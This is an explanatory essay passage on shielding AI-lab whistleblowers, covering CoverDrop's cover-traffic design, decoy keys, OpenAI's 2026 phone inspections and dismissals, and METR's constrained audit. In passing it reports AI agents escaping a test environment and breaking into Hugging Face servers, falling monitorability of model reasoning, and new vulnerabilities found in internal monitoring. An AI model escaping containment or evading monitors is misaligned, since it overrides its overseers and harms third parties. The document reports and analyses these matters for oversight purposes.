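3. The real message replaces the first dummy in a queue on her phone. When she leaves the app, it waits for a random time, typically about 10 minutes on average, and then sends the first two messages in the queue.
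4. The CoverNode, which runs on a machine in a secure room at the newspaper, collects messages from all readers. It removes the outer layer of encryption, discards the dummies and shuffles the real messages.
5. The CoverNode publishes a batch of fixed size, called a dead drop, and fills any empty places with new dummies. Each journalist's computer downloads the whole batch and tries its own key on every message. Only messages meant for that journalist open.

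An employer watching her connection sees two messages of the usual length, just as it would after any other reader's visit to the app. An observer at the newspaper's end sees many messages going in and a batch of constant size coming out. The CoverNode can identify her message as real but cannot read it, because only the journalist's key can remove the inner layer of encryption.

An attacker could try to isolate her message by flooding the CoverNode with messages of their own, so that hers was the only unfamiliar one in the batch. To make this harder, the CoverNode adds a new layer of encryption before publishing, which keeps the attacker from recognising their own messages.

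Several of these details changed between the research design and the released version.

| | 2022 design | Version deployed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the app sends messages | One every hour | Two after each visit to the app |
| Unsent messages on a seized phone | Visible as unsent messages | Mixed with dummies in a queue of eight |
| Wrong passphrase | App offers to start a new session | General error message, and nothing is lost |
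| Protection for the CoverNode | Isolated area of an Intel processor | Locked room and hardened machine, with processor isolation planned |

The hourly schedule proved impractical because phone operating systems restrict what apps can do in the background. It also delayed messages and wasted data on idle phones. Sending messages after each visit avoids these problems, and Hugenroth and colleagues argue that it reveals nothing more, since an observer can already see when someone uses the news app. The random delay hides the time a person spends writing a message. She isn't downloading articles while she writes, so without the delay, an unusually long gap between the last article and the outgoing messages could reveal that she had written one.

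### Delays and the need for many users

Hugenroth and colleagues illustrate the server's settings with an invented scenario of up to 5 million daily readers who each open the app twice. Their phones send up to 850,000 messages an hour, at most 100 of them real. The CoverNode publishes a batch of 500 messages once it has received 500,000, or after an hour if it has received at least 100,000. At 850,000 messages an hour, it publishes a batch about every 35 minutes.

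| Stage | Delay in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Her message waits on the phone | About 10 minutes on average |
| Her message waits at the CoverNode | 17–30 minutes on average |
| The reply waits at the CoverNode | 19–30 minutes on average |
| The reply waits for her app to download it | Until she next opens the app, with at most one download every 24 hours |

Her message could therefore reach the journalist's computer in under an hour, but she may not see the reply until the next day. Journalists at the 2019 workshops wanted to exchange several messages a day, because long waits make anxious sources give up.

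These settings would not suit a service used only by one lab's staff. If 1,000 employees each opened a reporting app twice a day, their phones would send 4,000 messages a day, and the CoverNode would take 25 days to collect 100,000. The operator could lower the thresholds, but each real message would then be mixed with fewer others. The news app avoids this problem because its readers have a reason to open it every day.

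### What a seized phone shows

The app also prepares every reader's phone in case it is searched. When a reader first opens the app, it creates an encrypted vault with a random passphrase that it never shows to anyone. If she later starts using Secure Messaging, the app gives her a new passphrase to memorise. An unused vault is the same size as one full of messages and looks equally random. The app updates the vault file's date every time it starts, so the date does not show when she last wrote to a journalist.

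Unlike a hidden volume, the vault has no decoy key. A coerced researcher can instead say that she has never used the feature and has no passphrase, which is true of most other readers.

The screens also help hide whether a reader has used the feature. According to the University of Cambridge, its home screen always offers a choice between getting started and checking a message vault, even if the reader already has an account. The error message for a wrong passphrase makes clear that a failed attempt does not mean anyone has used the feature. Hugenroth and colleagues included this for users who are forced to try to unlock it.

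On most phones, the passphrase is three words drawn from a list of 7,776. This gives about 470 billion combinations, too few to stop a coercer who copied the vault and guessed on thousands of computers at once. The app therefore makes every guess depend on a secret inside the phone's secure element, a chip designed never to release its keys. Each guess takes about a second on that one phone, so trying every combination would take nearly 15,000 years. Only about half of the Android phones in The Guardian's estimate had a suitable chip. The others use five words and a calculation that needs a lot of memory.

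Unsent messages need separate protection because the app must be able to send them while the vault is locked. They wait in a queue that always holds eight encrypted messages, some of which may be dummies, each with a 128-bit tag. The app computes a real message's tag from the message and a secret key in the vault, and gives each dummy a random tag. Without the passphrase, a coercer cannot tell whether the queue contains eight real messages or none. The app can still send the first two messages in the queue, since it does not have to distinguish real messages from dummies to send them.

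### How much cover other people provide

An employer investigating a leak already knows the source is probably on its staff, so millions of readers elsewhere give her little cover. Her protection depends on how many of her colleagues have the same app for ordinary reasons.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 10 of whom are reporters. Before examining any phones, the employer should put the chance that a particular employee is a reporter at 1%. It then finds the tool on her phone. Let R mean that she is a reporter and T that she has the tool. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

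$$P(R\mid T)=\frac{P(T\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(T\mid R)\,P(R)+P(T\mid \text{not }R)\,P(\text{not }R)}.$$

Assume that every reporter has the tool, so P(T | R) = 1. If nobody else has it, the second term in the denominator is zero and the employer can be certain that she is a reporter. If 500 of the other 990 employees have it for ordinary reasons, the result is

$$P(R\mid T)=\frac{1\times 0.01}{1\times 0.01+\frac{500}{990}\times 0.99}=\frac{0.01}{0.51}\approx 2\%.$$

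If 10 of the 510 people with the tool are reporting safety concerns, the employer would have to question 50 people with nothing to confess for every one who is reporting.

| Other employees with the tool | Chance that a person found with it is a reporter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 10% |
| 500 | 2% |
| 990 | 1% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred or so ordinary users. But an American AI lab may not have that many employees with a British newspaper's app, however many readers The Guardian has in total.

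Having the app is also weaker evidence than using it. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues count the anonymity set by daily active users, because an observer of the whole network can tell active phones from idle ones. If all 10 reporters open the app one day but only 40 of the other 500 people do, the chance that an active user is a reporter rises from 2% to 20%. Cover traffic hides what someone does during a visit, but it doesn't hide that a researcher has suddenly started opening the app every day.

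The group can shrink further when the newspaper publishes a story. If only four people knew about the failed test and two of them have the app, an employer who believes the source used the app is left with two suspects. As with the audits that Richter and Kusner study, a confidential channel does not hide what can be inferred from the report. The CoverNode has no control over what appears in print, though a journalist can leave out identifying details.

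### SecureDrop and the visibility of Tor

Sources who use SecureDrop, which many newsrooms use to receive documents, connect through Tor, so even the newspaper does not learn their internet addresses. Secure Messaging lacks this protection because the source's phone connects to the newspaper's ordinary servers. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that those servers should generally refuse connections from Tor to make spam easier to limit.

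The drawback of SecureDrop is that Tor use may be visible on a monitored network. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues imagine a government that knows one of 67 civil servants leaked a document. If the security service can see which of them downloaded Tor, it may be able to identify the leaker without knowing what anyone sent. This is close to the first row of the table, in which only reporters have the tool. A network operator can also block Tor alone, but it is harder to block Secure Messaging without disrupting the rest of the news app.

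Secure Messaging cannot replace SecureDrop, because it carries only short texts. Hugenroth and colleagues see the two as complementary, with the app used for first contact and SecureDrop or the post for documents. At The Guardian, a small technical team handles SecureDrop messages and passes them to journalists, which slows replies. When an AI-lab insider switches to SecureDrop to send test logs, she also loses the cover traffic from other readers that hid what she was doing.

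*The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, July 2026) presented a new end-to-end encrypted protocol for SecureDrop. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Security audit of new SecureDrop Inbox completed* reports one medium-severity and three low-severity problems in a prerelease version of its new app for journalists.

In September, SecureDrop's *Warning sources against using AI chatbots* announced new wording for newsrooms' contact pages. The new wording warns that chatbots and search engines linked to a source's identity may expose her while she prepares a disclosure. This risk is unusually direct at an AI lab, where the employer may run the chatbot and hold its logs.

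### Where the protection stops

The Guardian's *CoverDrop* states that a seized phone shows no evidence of contact with a journalist "so long as the decryption passphrase is not known". A coercer who watches or films the researcher typing the passphrase can open the vault and read her messages. She can then no longer credibly deny using the feature, and she has no second passphrase that opens an innocent conversation. *This message will self destruct* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that messages disappear after 14 days, which limits how much an opened vault reveals but does not hide a recent report.

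A coercer who can see the screen does not need the passphrase to tell that someone is using Secure Messaging. The feature has a dark colour scheme to show users that they have entered a separate part of the app. Hugenroth and colleagues admit that this makes it easier for someone nearby to recognise, but they accept the risk.

They also say that the app gives only limited protection on a phone fully compromised by spyware such as Pegasus, which can record the screen and the user's actions. The design assumes that sources use their own phones. If a lab issued the phone and installed software with similar access, cover traffic would hide the message from anyone watching the network, but the lab could still read it on the device.

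Like most hidden volumes, the vault is also vulnerable to a coercer who copies it more than once, because any change to its contents shows that the phone's owner used Secure Messaging between copies. Hugenroth and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that people notice when someone takes their phone. An optional mechanism for Android protects against comparing copies, but the white paper does not claim this protection for the app as a whole.

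Other parts of the news app can also leave traces of Secure Messaging use. For example, a crash report might name the screen that was open when the app failed. The developers require the Android app to stop its crash-monitoring software when someone opens Secure Messaging, and they exclude the feature's files from phone backups. But The Guardian describes these leaks as a continuing problem with no definite solution.

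A source must also trust the newspaper. Anyone who obtained the CoverNode's private keys and had recorded the incoming traffic could separate real messages from dummies and trace them to their senders, although the texts would remain encrypted. Each decryption key lasts two weeks, which limits how much one stolen key reveals. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues proposed passing messages through several newspapers' servers in turn, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them, but the Guardian's version does not do this.

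The journalist's computer also has an encrypted vault, but the journalist has no way to deny that it holds messages, because everyone expects a journalist to have the software. If a court or state forces the journalist to open the vault, the messages do not automatically include the source's name or phone number. But journalists usually learn who their sources are, because they need to check that a person making claims about a company works there.

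### The audit and how many people use it

The security firm 7ASecurity examined CoverDrop in January and February 2024, more than a year before the public launch. Its *Pentest Report* lists seven vulnerabilities and 26 less serious weaknesses found in 44 working days. The Open Technology Fund, which paid for the work, says that none of the 33 was of critical or high severity and that the developers fixed all seven vulnerabilities. The developers also fully or largely resolved 21 of the weaknesses.

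Two of the vulnerabilities would have mattered to an insider whose employer demanded her unlocked phone. The Android test app kept the passphrase in memory, where someone with access to the device might recover it. The app also did not require the passphrase again, even hours later, if the user left the messages open and switched to another app. On an iPhone, the messages stayed accessible for about five minutes.

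The audit covered sample apps that other newspapers could adapt, but not The Guardian's own apps or the program that journalists now use to read messages, which was then still in development. As of December 2026, no later audit of CoverDrop appears to be public, so the finished system has had less outside testing than the 2024 results might suggest.

The Guardian does not appear to have published how many people use Secure Messaging. A University of Cambridge seminar notice (2025) says only that millions use the news app that contains it. Hackaday's *Secure communication buried in a news app* (March 2026) described the system as part of every copy of that app. For an insider at a lab, the more useful number is how many of her colleagues open the app on an ordinary day, and her employer may be better able to find that out than she is.

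## OpenAI's inspection of three researchers' phones in 2026

Cover traffic hides a source from someone watching the network, but an employer that suspects someone can ask to see her phone. OpenAI reportedly did this with three safety researchers in September 2026. This resembles the situation decoy keys are meant for, although nobody has shown that the three were whistleblowers or that they leaked anything. They deny leaking, and OpenAI's public statements contain few specifics.

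### From a news article to three dismissals

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied monitorability, which is whether people can follow an AI model's written reasoning well enough to notice when something is going wrong. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that The Information published an article about OpenAI's new Astra model on 1 September. The model's design reportedly improves performance but makes its reasoning steps less visible to people. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to trace its source.

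The Wall Street Journal's account of what followed also appeared in Hindustan Times on 23 October, under the title *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). According to Free Press Journal's summary, OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI-safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI's security team called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

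According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the team found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Greenblatt, who then worked at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research. This Signal setting deletes messages after a chosen time. Free Press Journal attributes the chats to only some of the three researchers.

OpenAI dismissed all three, reportedly about a week after the inspections. Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the news broke. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) is timestamped 2:04 p.m. Eastern that day, or 11:04 a.m. in San Francisco, so the dismissals happened by that morning, and possibly on 30 September.

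Korbak wrote that he was called into a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety and told that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

### What each side has said

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also told CBS News that it had found a pattern of misconduct. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

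Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny that they were The Information's source and say they do not know who was. They add that they had no motive, because the article damaged their own efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that people cannot monitor. They also deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The letter does not mention the phones or Signal. According to Constantin, the researchers say they never gave confidential OpenAI information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt has issued his own denial.

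The next day, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" in a post quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which described a "breach of trust". OpenAI told Forlini that there had been several violations, and did not connect them with the researchers' work on an earlier security incident.

In that incident, which OpenAI revealed in July, the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

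Each researcher has given a separate explanation for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason, as the researcher describes it | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | "The way I communicated with METR", which OpenAI told him orally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies in force at the time |
| Balesni | "Speaking too much to third-party safety organisations" | He coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
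| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked |

Wang gives the most detailed account in the letter. She says her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without labeling whose they were. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she says she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

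The two sides disagree about the rules as well as the facts. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying the three broke "clear policies". Korbak and colleagues reply that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Both could be right, since a company can have a clear rule against sharing secrets but no settled rule on what an employee may tell an auditor. Balesni's reply may likewise reflect a disagreement with OpenAI about which details were sensitive.

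In a comparable dispute in April 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Without those answers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the three were whistleblowers.

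In the letter, the lawmakers wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. According to Constantin's summary, the letter also says two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

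Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI whom Nolan quotes, was more cautious than the lawmakers. He declined to judge the dismissals because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom. He treated whether the law protects disclosures to private groups as a separate question.

### Suspicion came before the phones

OpenAI's investigation reportedly started with a news article, so a decoy key could not have prevented it. The researchers' work may also have drawn attention to them before anyone looked at a phone. Korbak had helped find out why monitorability had fallen in Astra-class models, and Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve it. An employer looking for someone who understood the Astra design and cared about its effect on monitorability would naturally have considered both.

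Once suspicion exists, a decoy key can stop a phone from adding to it, but cannot remove it. Let p be the employer's estimate, before it sees the phone, of the chance that an employee leaked. Let q be the chance that a leaker's phone would look harmless, and assume that an innocent person's phone always does. After seeing a harmless-looking phone, the employer should revise its estimate to

$$P(\text{leaked}\mid\text{harmless phone})=\frac{pq}{pq+1-p}.$$

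| Suspicion before the inspection | Leakers' phones never look harmless (q = 0) | One in ten does (q = 0.1) | Half do (q = 0.5) | All do (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 9% | 33% | 50% |

An innocent researcher can clear herself by unlocking her phone if nobody has a decoy, but she remains as suspect as before if every leaker has a perfect one. Czeskis and colleagues made a similar point about people who have no hidden files and cannot prove it. The table suggests that the harm to innocent staff begins well before decoys become universal. If half of all leakers had one, a researcher who began at even odds of being a leaker would still be 33% likely to be one after showing a phone with nothing incriminating on it.

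Disappearing messages also raise q, because a leaker's old chats may be gone before anyone inspects the phone. A researcher who uses them for ordinary privacy is therefore less able to clear herself, even though she hasn't lied.

### The demand to unlock

A decoy key could have mattered most when the security team asked the three researchers to unlock their phones. In some respects, a decoy would have been easier to use there than on a work laptop. The phones were personal, and no public account suggests that OpenAI managed them or had copied them earlier. The reported inspection also depended on what the owners were willing to open.

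Most deniable encryption designed since 1997 would have been irrelevant, because it only helps someone give a false explanation of a recorded ciphertext. OpenAI's staff reportedly asked to see chats inside an unlocked app, where the phone had already decrypted whatever messages remained. A sender with perfect false random numbers for every message could still have had to show the real text on the screen.

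A defense would have had to change what the unlocked phone displayed, the way a hidden volume changes what someone sees on a disk. But a phone is harder to fake convincingly than a disk. An encrypted disk may plausibly hold nothing but tax records, while a phone in daily use contains messages from family, friends and colleagues, and colleagues at the same company have their own copies. If a manager had messaged a researcher the week before and the message was missing from her phone, the security team would know something was wrong.

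The penalty for being caught with a decoy would also have been severe. OpenAI justified the dismissals by its need for "a high degree of trust", and giving the company's investigators a false key would clearly breach that trust. If an employee had shared something the rules arguably allowed, being caught with a decoy would have turned a dispute about policy into a proven deception. Korbak and colleagues believe they acted within their mandates, so a decoy would have put their later public defence at risk.

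### A visible contact and disappearing messages

The evidence OpenAI reportedly found was a contact and a setting, neither of which shows what anyone wrote. A decoy key that replaced the text of a conversation would have left Greenblatt's name at the top, and OpenAI could still have asked why a researcher was messaging him.

A false key would have had to hide the entire conversation to remove that evidence. This is closer to undetectability than to the deniability of messages that the 1997 paper offers. Greenblatt did not work for OpenAI, so the company had less power to make him show his copy than to make its own staff show theirs. But other people could have known about the contact. Two of the researchers' jobs involved talking to outside safety organisations, and OpenAI had given Redwood, among other groups, temporary access after the Hugging Face break-in. A chat with someone at Redwood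 could have had an ordinary work explanation, which a researcher would lose by denying that the chat existed.

Disappearing messages are a weaker ground for suspicion than they may first appear. Their value as evidence depends on how much more often leakers use them than innocent people in similar jobs do. In odds form, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{setting on}\mid\text{leaked})}{P(\text{setting on}\mid\text{did not leak})}.$$

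Suppose 90% of leakers use disappearing messages with outside contacts, and an employer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular employee is a leaker. If only 10% of innocent staff use disappearing messages this way, finding the setting on the employee's phone raises that chance to 50%. If 60% do, it rises only to about 14%. These percentages are invented, and no public data show how common the setting is among AI-safety researchers. They may well use it more than other employees, since they often discuss sensitive subjects and know that phones can be lost or hacked.

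The employer also has a reasonable concern about disappearing messages. If staff use them to discuss confidential work, the company cannot later check what information got out. It might therefore ban them without assuming that everyone who uses them is a leaker. The public accounts do not establish whether OpenAI had such a rule.

Canetti and colleagues argued in 1997 that false data that check out are more credible than a claim to have deleted the real data, and the reported inspection partly supports this. An investigator can see the gap that deletion leaves, and a decoy fills it with something harmless. A decoy conversation with the setting switched off might have removed one reason for suspicion at OpenAI, but the contact with Greenblatt and everything the company knew from other sources would have remained.

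### A dismissal that needed no proof of content

OpenAI has not published any messages from the researchers' phones, and it did not need any to dismiss them, since most of its staff work at will. This weakens a decoy key more than any flaw in its cryptography, because the key only hides what someone wrote, and an employer can dismiss at-will staff without that evidence.

A simple decision rule shows how little evidence an employer may need. Let C be the cost to the company of dismissing an innocent researcher, and L the cost of keeping someone who leaks. If p is now the company's estimate after the inspection, dismissal is cheaper than doing nothing when

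$$p>\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If a leak would harm a company nine times as much as a mistaken dismissal, the company does better by dismissing anyone who is more than 10% likely to have leaked. A court that considers a wrongful conviction nine times worse than a wrongful acquittal would need to be more than 90% sure to convict. So if a decoy kept suspicion of a researcher at 15%, the company would still dismiss the researcher, even though the court would acquit a defendant at that level of suspicion.

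The rule leaves out fairness and legal requirements, and a company may have options between dismissal and doing nothing. Still, it helps explain why public attention might protect staff even if it adds no evidence about what they did. Press coverage, questions from Congress and resentment among colleagues all raise C. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If the company loses researchers or outside partners over the dismissals, it will expect a higher C for the next one.

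None of the reasons in the researchers' own accounts clearly depends on the text of a Signal message. In Wang's case, the reason involved what she had opened in an executive's email inbox, which OpenAI controlled, and even a perfect decoy on her phone would not have changed that. In Korbak's case, it involved his communication with an auditor whom OpenAI had asked him to deal with, and his colleagues presumably knew about at least some of that communication.

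The letter also mentions rumours about a shared board-level memo. The researchers say nobody at OpenAI ever put this allegation to them. A false key lets an insider respond to a demand for a file, but not to an accusation that the employer never raises with them.

The researchers' public defence may depend on real records. They say that senior people supported their work and that Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details. Authentic messages could support those claims if the dispute reached a court or an independent investigation. O'Neill and colleagues raised this problem when they warned against deniable encryption for people who may later want to prove what they sent. Disappearing messages create the same problem because they may delete proof that a conversation was harmless.

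### Whether decoy keys would shelter spies

A decoy key would protect an employee who sold the company's secrets just as well as one who reported a danger, because the encryption works the same way whatever the reason for hiding a message. A coercer who cannot tell FAIL from PASS also cannot tell a safety report from a description of a stolen design. This objection is serious because a decoy key conceals the content of a message, which may be the only thing that distinguishes the two cases.

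Labs have good reasons to investigate their own staff. Free Press Journal mentions that an OpenAI engineer was arrested some weeks earlier, accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The article reports no link between the engineer and the three researchers, but a company that believes someone has recorded its executives cannot be expected to take every employee's word about their phone.

Leaks can also harm safety work. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Astra article undermined their attempt to negotiate limits across the industry. The journalist's source may have meant the disclosure as a warning, but researchers who shared the worry about monitorability considered the result damaging. An attempt to trace a worried insider's leak is therefore not always retaliation.

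One reply is that spies have other ways to hide. A government that recruits an engineer can supply a separate phone or arrange meetings in person, so denying decoy keys to ordinary staff would do little to hinder it. It could also bug a meeting room without leaving any message on the engineer's phone. Phone inspections are more likely to expose people who use their own phones under their own names, including researchers whose jobs involve talking to outsiders.

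This reply is persuasive for well-supported foreign agents but less so for an employee who decides alone to sell a design to a competitor. That employee may have no training or special equipment, and would benefit from an easy and widely used decoy. An honest reporter would need the tool to be common for cover, but the more common it became, the more likely the employee selling the design would be to have it already.

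Another reply is that a lab can protect its most valuable files without reading anyone's messages, by restricting access to them and watching for large transfers. A model's weights, the trained numbers it consists of, take up far more space than a safety report. Sending one terabyte of weights through The Guardian's Secure Messaging, for instance, would take about two billion messages, or a billion visits to the app.

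Limits on file size protect weights but not ideas. An employee could describe the central trick behind a new architecture in a few sentences, which would fit in one or two of those messages. The suspected leak at OpenAI reportedly concerned model designs, so these limits would not have addressed the company's concern.

The objection is weaker against a channel that reaches only certain recipients. Someone who wants to sell a design gains little from a service that delivers messages only to a safety regulator, unless the regulator has a spy or poor security. A newspaper's tool is harder to defend this way, because a journalist may publish a technical secret and competitors can read it. A hidden volume or a second version of a phone doesn't restrict what its owner stores or who eventually receives it.

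The case for all-purpose decoys on lab employees' phones is weak, because they would help some thieves hide what they had taken and would probably not have saved the three researchers' jobs at OpenAI. A lab could also reasonably ban such tools as a condition of access to its most sensitive work, and could then dismiss an employee for having one, whatever it contained. These problems with decoys do not justify unlimited searches of personal phones, though, because a search that finds only a contact and a privacy setting also fails to distinguish a spy from a safety researcher.

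## Outside evaluators and the need to prove who is reporting

Ryan Greenblatt, the outsider in the Signal chats that OpenAI reportedly found, had worked on OpenAI's premises a few weeks earlier, investigating the Hugging Face break-in with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. Their report and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) name all three investigators. If confidential details of that investigation had leaked from the evaluators' side, OpenAI would have had three obvious suspects, whereas an employee who reports a concern may be one of hundreds who could have done so.

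### Six days at OpenAI

The terms of the visit are public because OpenAI agreed at the outset that the evaluators could describe them in outline. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first offered two days at the end of July and then invited the team back twice in August, for six days in all. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It had to ask OpenAI for data because it could not retrieve any itself. It also could not query the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to that model either.

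The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. They covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together over 18 days. The team could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the outline of the terms. The private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

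The evaluators still had some leverage. They pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, and OpenAI responded with further visits and more data. The number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300. A lab that wants a credible outside report has a reason to fix the flaws that the report would otherwise list, but a lab can also choose not to invite evaluators.

### Pressure without a demand

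Evaluators can face pressure without anyone making an explicit demand, such as an order to unlock a phone. METR writes in a footnote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. No public account suggests that OpenAI threatened anyone, and it had no need to, because the evaluators already knew that their access depended on the company's goodwill.

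Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

OpenAI continued to give METR access after the August report. In October, METR published the results of three weeks of tests on OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities. So a lab may tolerate a good deal of criticism. But outsiders can't tell how much milder the August report was because its authors wanted to be invited back.

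Other labs have similar control over what the public sees. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and sent each company a private report. METR could then use only the non-public evidence that the companies approved. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreements. In an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risks, METR asked the company to confirm several assumptions the review depended on, but could not publish the answers. METR's reviewers could draw on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report when they wrote the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers can't check this kind of evidence, so they have to decide whether they trust METR.

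METR's own rules help it keep the labs' trust, but they also narrow the list of suspects further, to very few people for any particular leak. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff must not comment on labs based on non-public information, and new employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews.

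METR also manages its staff's computers. Only approved applications can run on them, and most platforms send their logs to a central monitoring system. METR would probably notice an unapproved encryption program before any lab had reason to ask about one.

### New promises of access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. Nolan reports that groups such as METR would verify Anthropic's safety practices as well as assess its models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay but did not make similar promises.

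On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
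3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a sentence that leaves room for later laws. Neither account mentions a right for the auditor to publish, so a finding could reach the board and go no further.

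State laws go beyond promises. In September, California set up frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under such a law, a developer can't drop audits after an unwelcome finding, but it may be able to hire a more agreeable auditor. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warn of this conflict of interest when the choice of auditor is not independent.

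### Why a decoy key fits this role poorly

In the Hugging Face investigation, there was nothing for a decoy key to hide from OpenAI, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts and read the evaluators' findings first. The remaining question was how much the public could read, and a decoy key would not have affected that.

An audit finding is also credible because identifiable people sign it and can answer questions about their methods. If an evaluator showed a lab a decoy draft with milder conclusions, the lab could later use that draft to discredit the real one. Because METR works with several competing developers, a single decoy found on an evaluator's laptop would give all of them a reason to deny it access.

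A decoy also may not protect an evaluator who reports something she saw outside the agreed questions. Suppose one of three evaluators notices that a lab has switched off a safeguard, and the lab refuses to let the team report it. She privately tells a regulator, who asks the lab about that safeguard. If the lab rules out its own staff, it can put the chance that each evaluator was the source at about one in three. Perfect decoys on all three phones would not change that figure.

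### Signing as a member of a group

The regulator in this example also needs evidence that the report comes from an insider, because anyone, including a competitor of the lab, can send in a story about a disabled safeguard. The evaluator could prove her access by adding details that only an insider would know, but those details would help the lab identify her. An ordinary digital signature would also prove her access, but it would name her. Deniable encryption does not help either, because it is designed so that the sender cannot prove what she wrote.

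*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) proposed ring signatures, which prove that some member of a group signed a message without showing which one. In the paper's example, a cabinet member wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. He signs the story using a "ring" made up of the whole cabinet. The journalist can check that someone in the cabinet signed it, and can print the signature so readers can check too. If a judge later orders the journalist to reveal the source, the signed document does not show which member signed it.

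In an ordinary signature scheme, the signer uses a private key to produce a number that anyone can check with the matching public key. A ring signature uses the public keys of all the members and the private key of one. The others don't have to agree to take part, or even know about it. Each member i has a trapdoor permutation gᵢ, such as RSA, which only that member can run backwards. To sign as member s of a ring of r people, the signer goes through five steps:

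1. She computes a short fingerprint of the message and uses it as the key k of an ordinary cipher, E.
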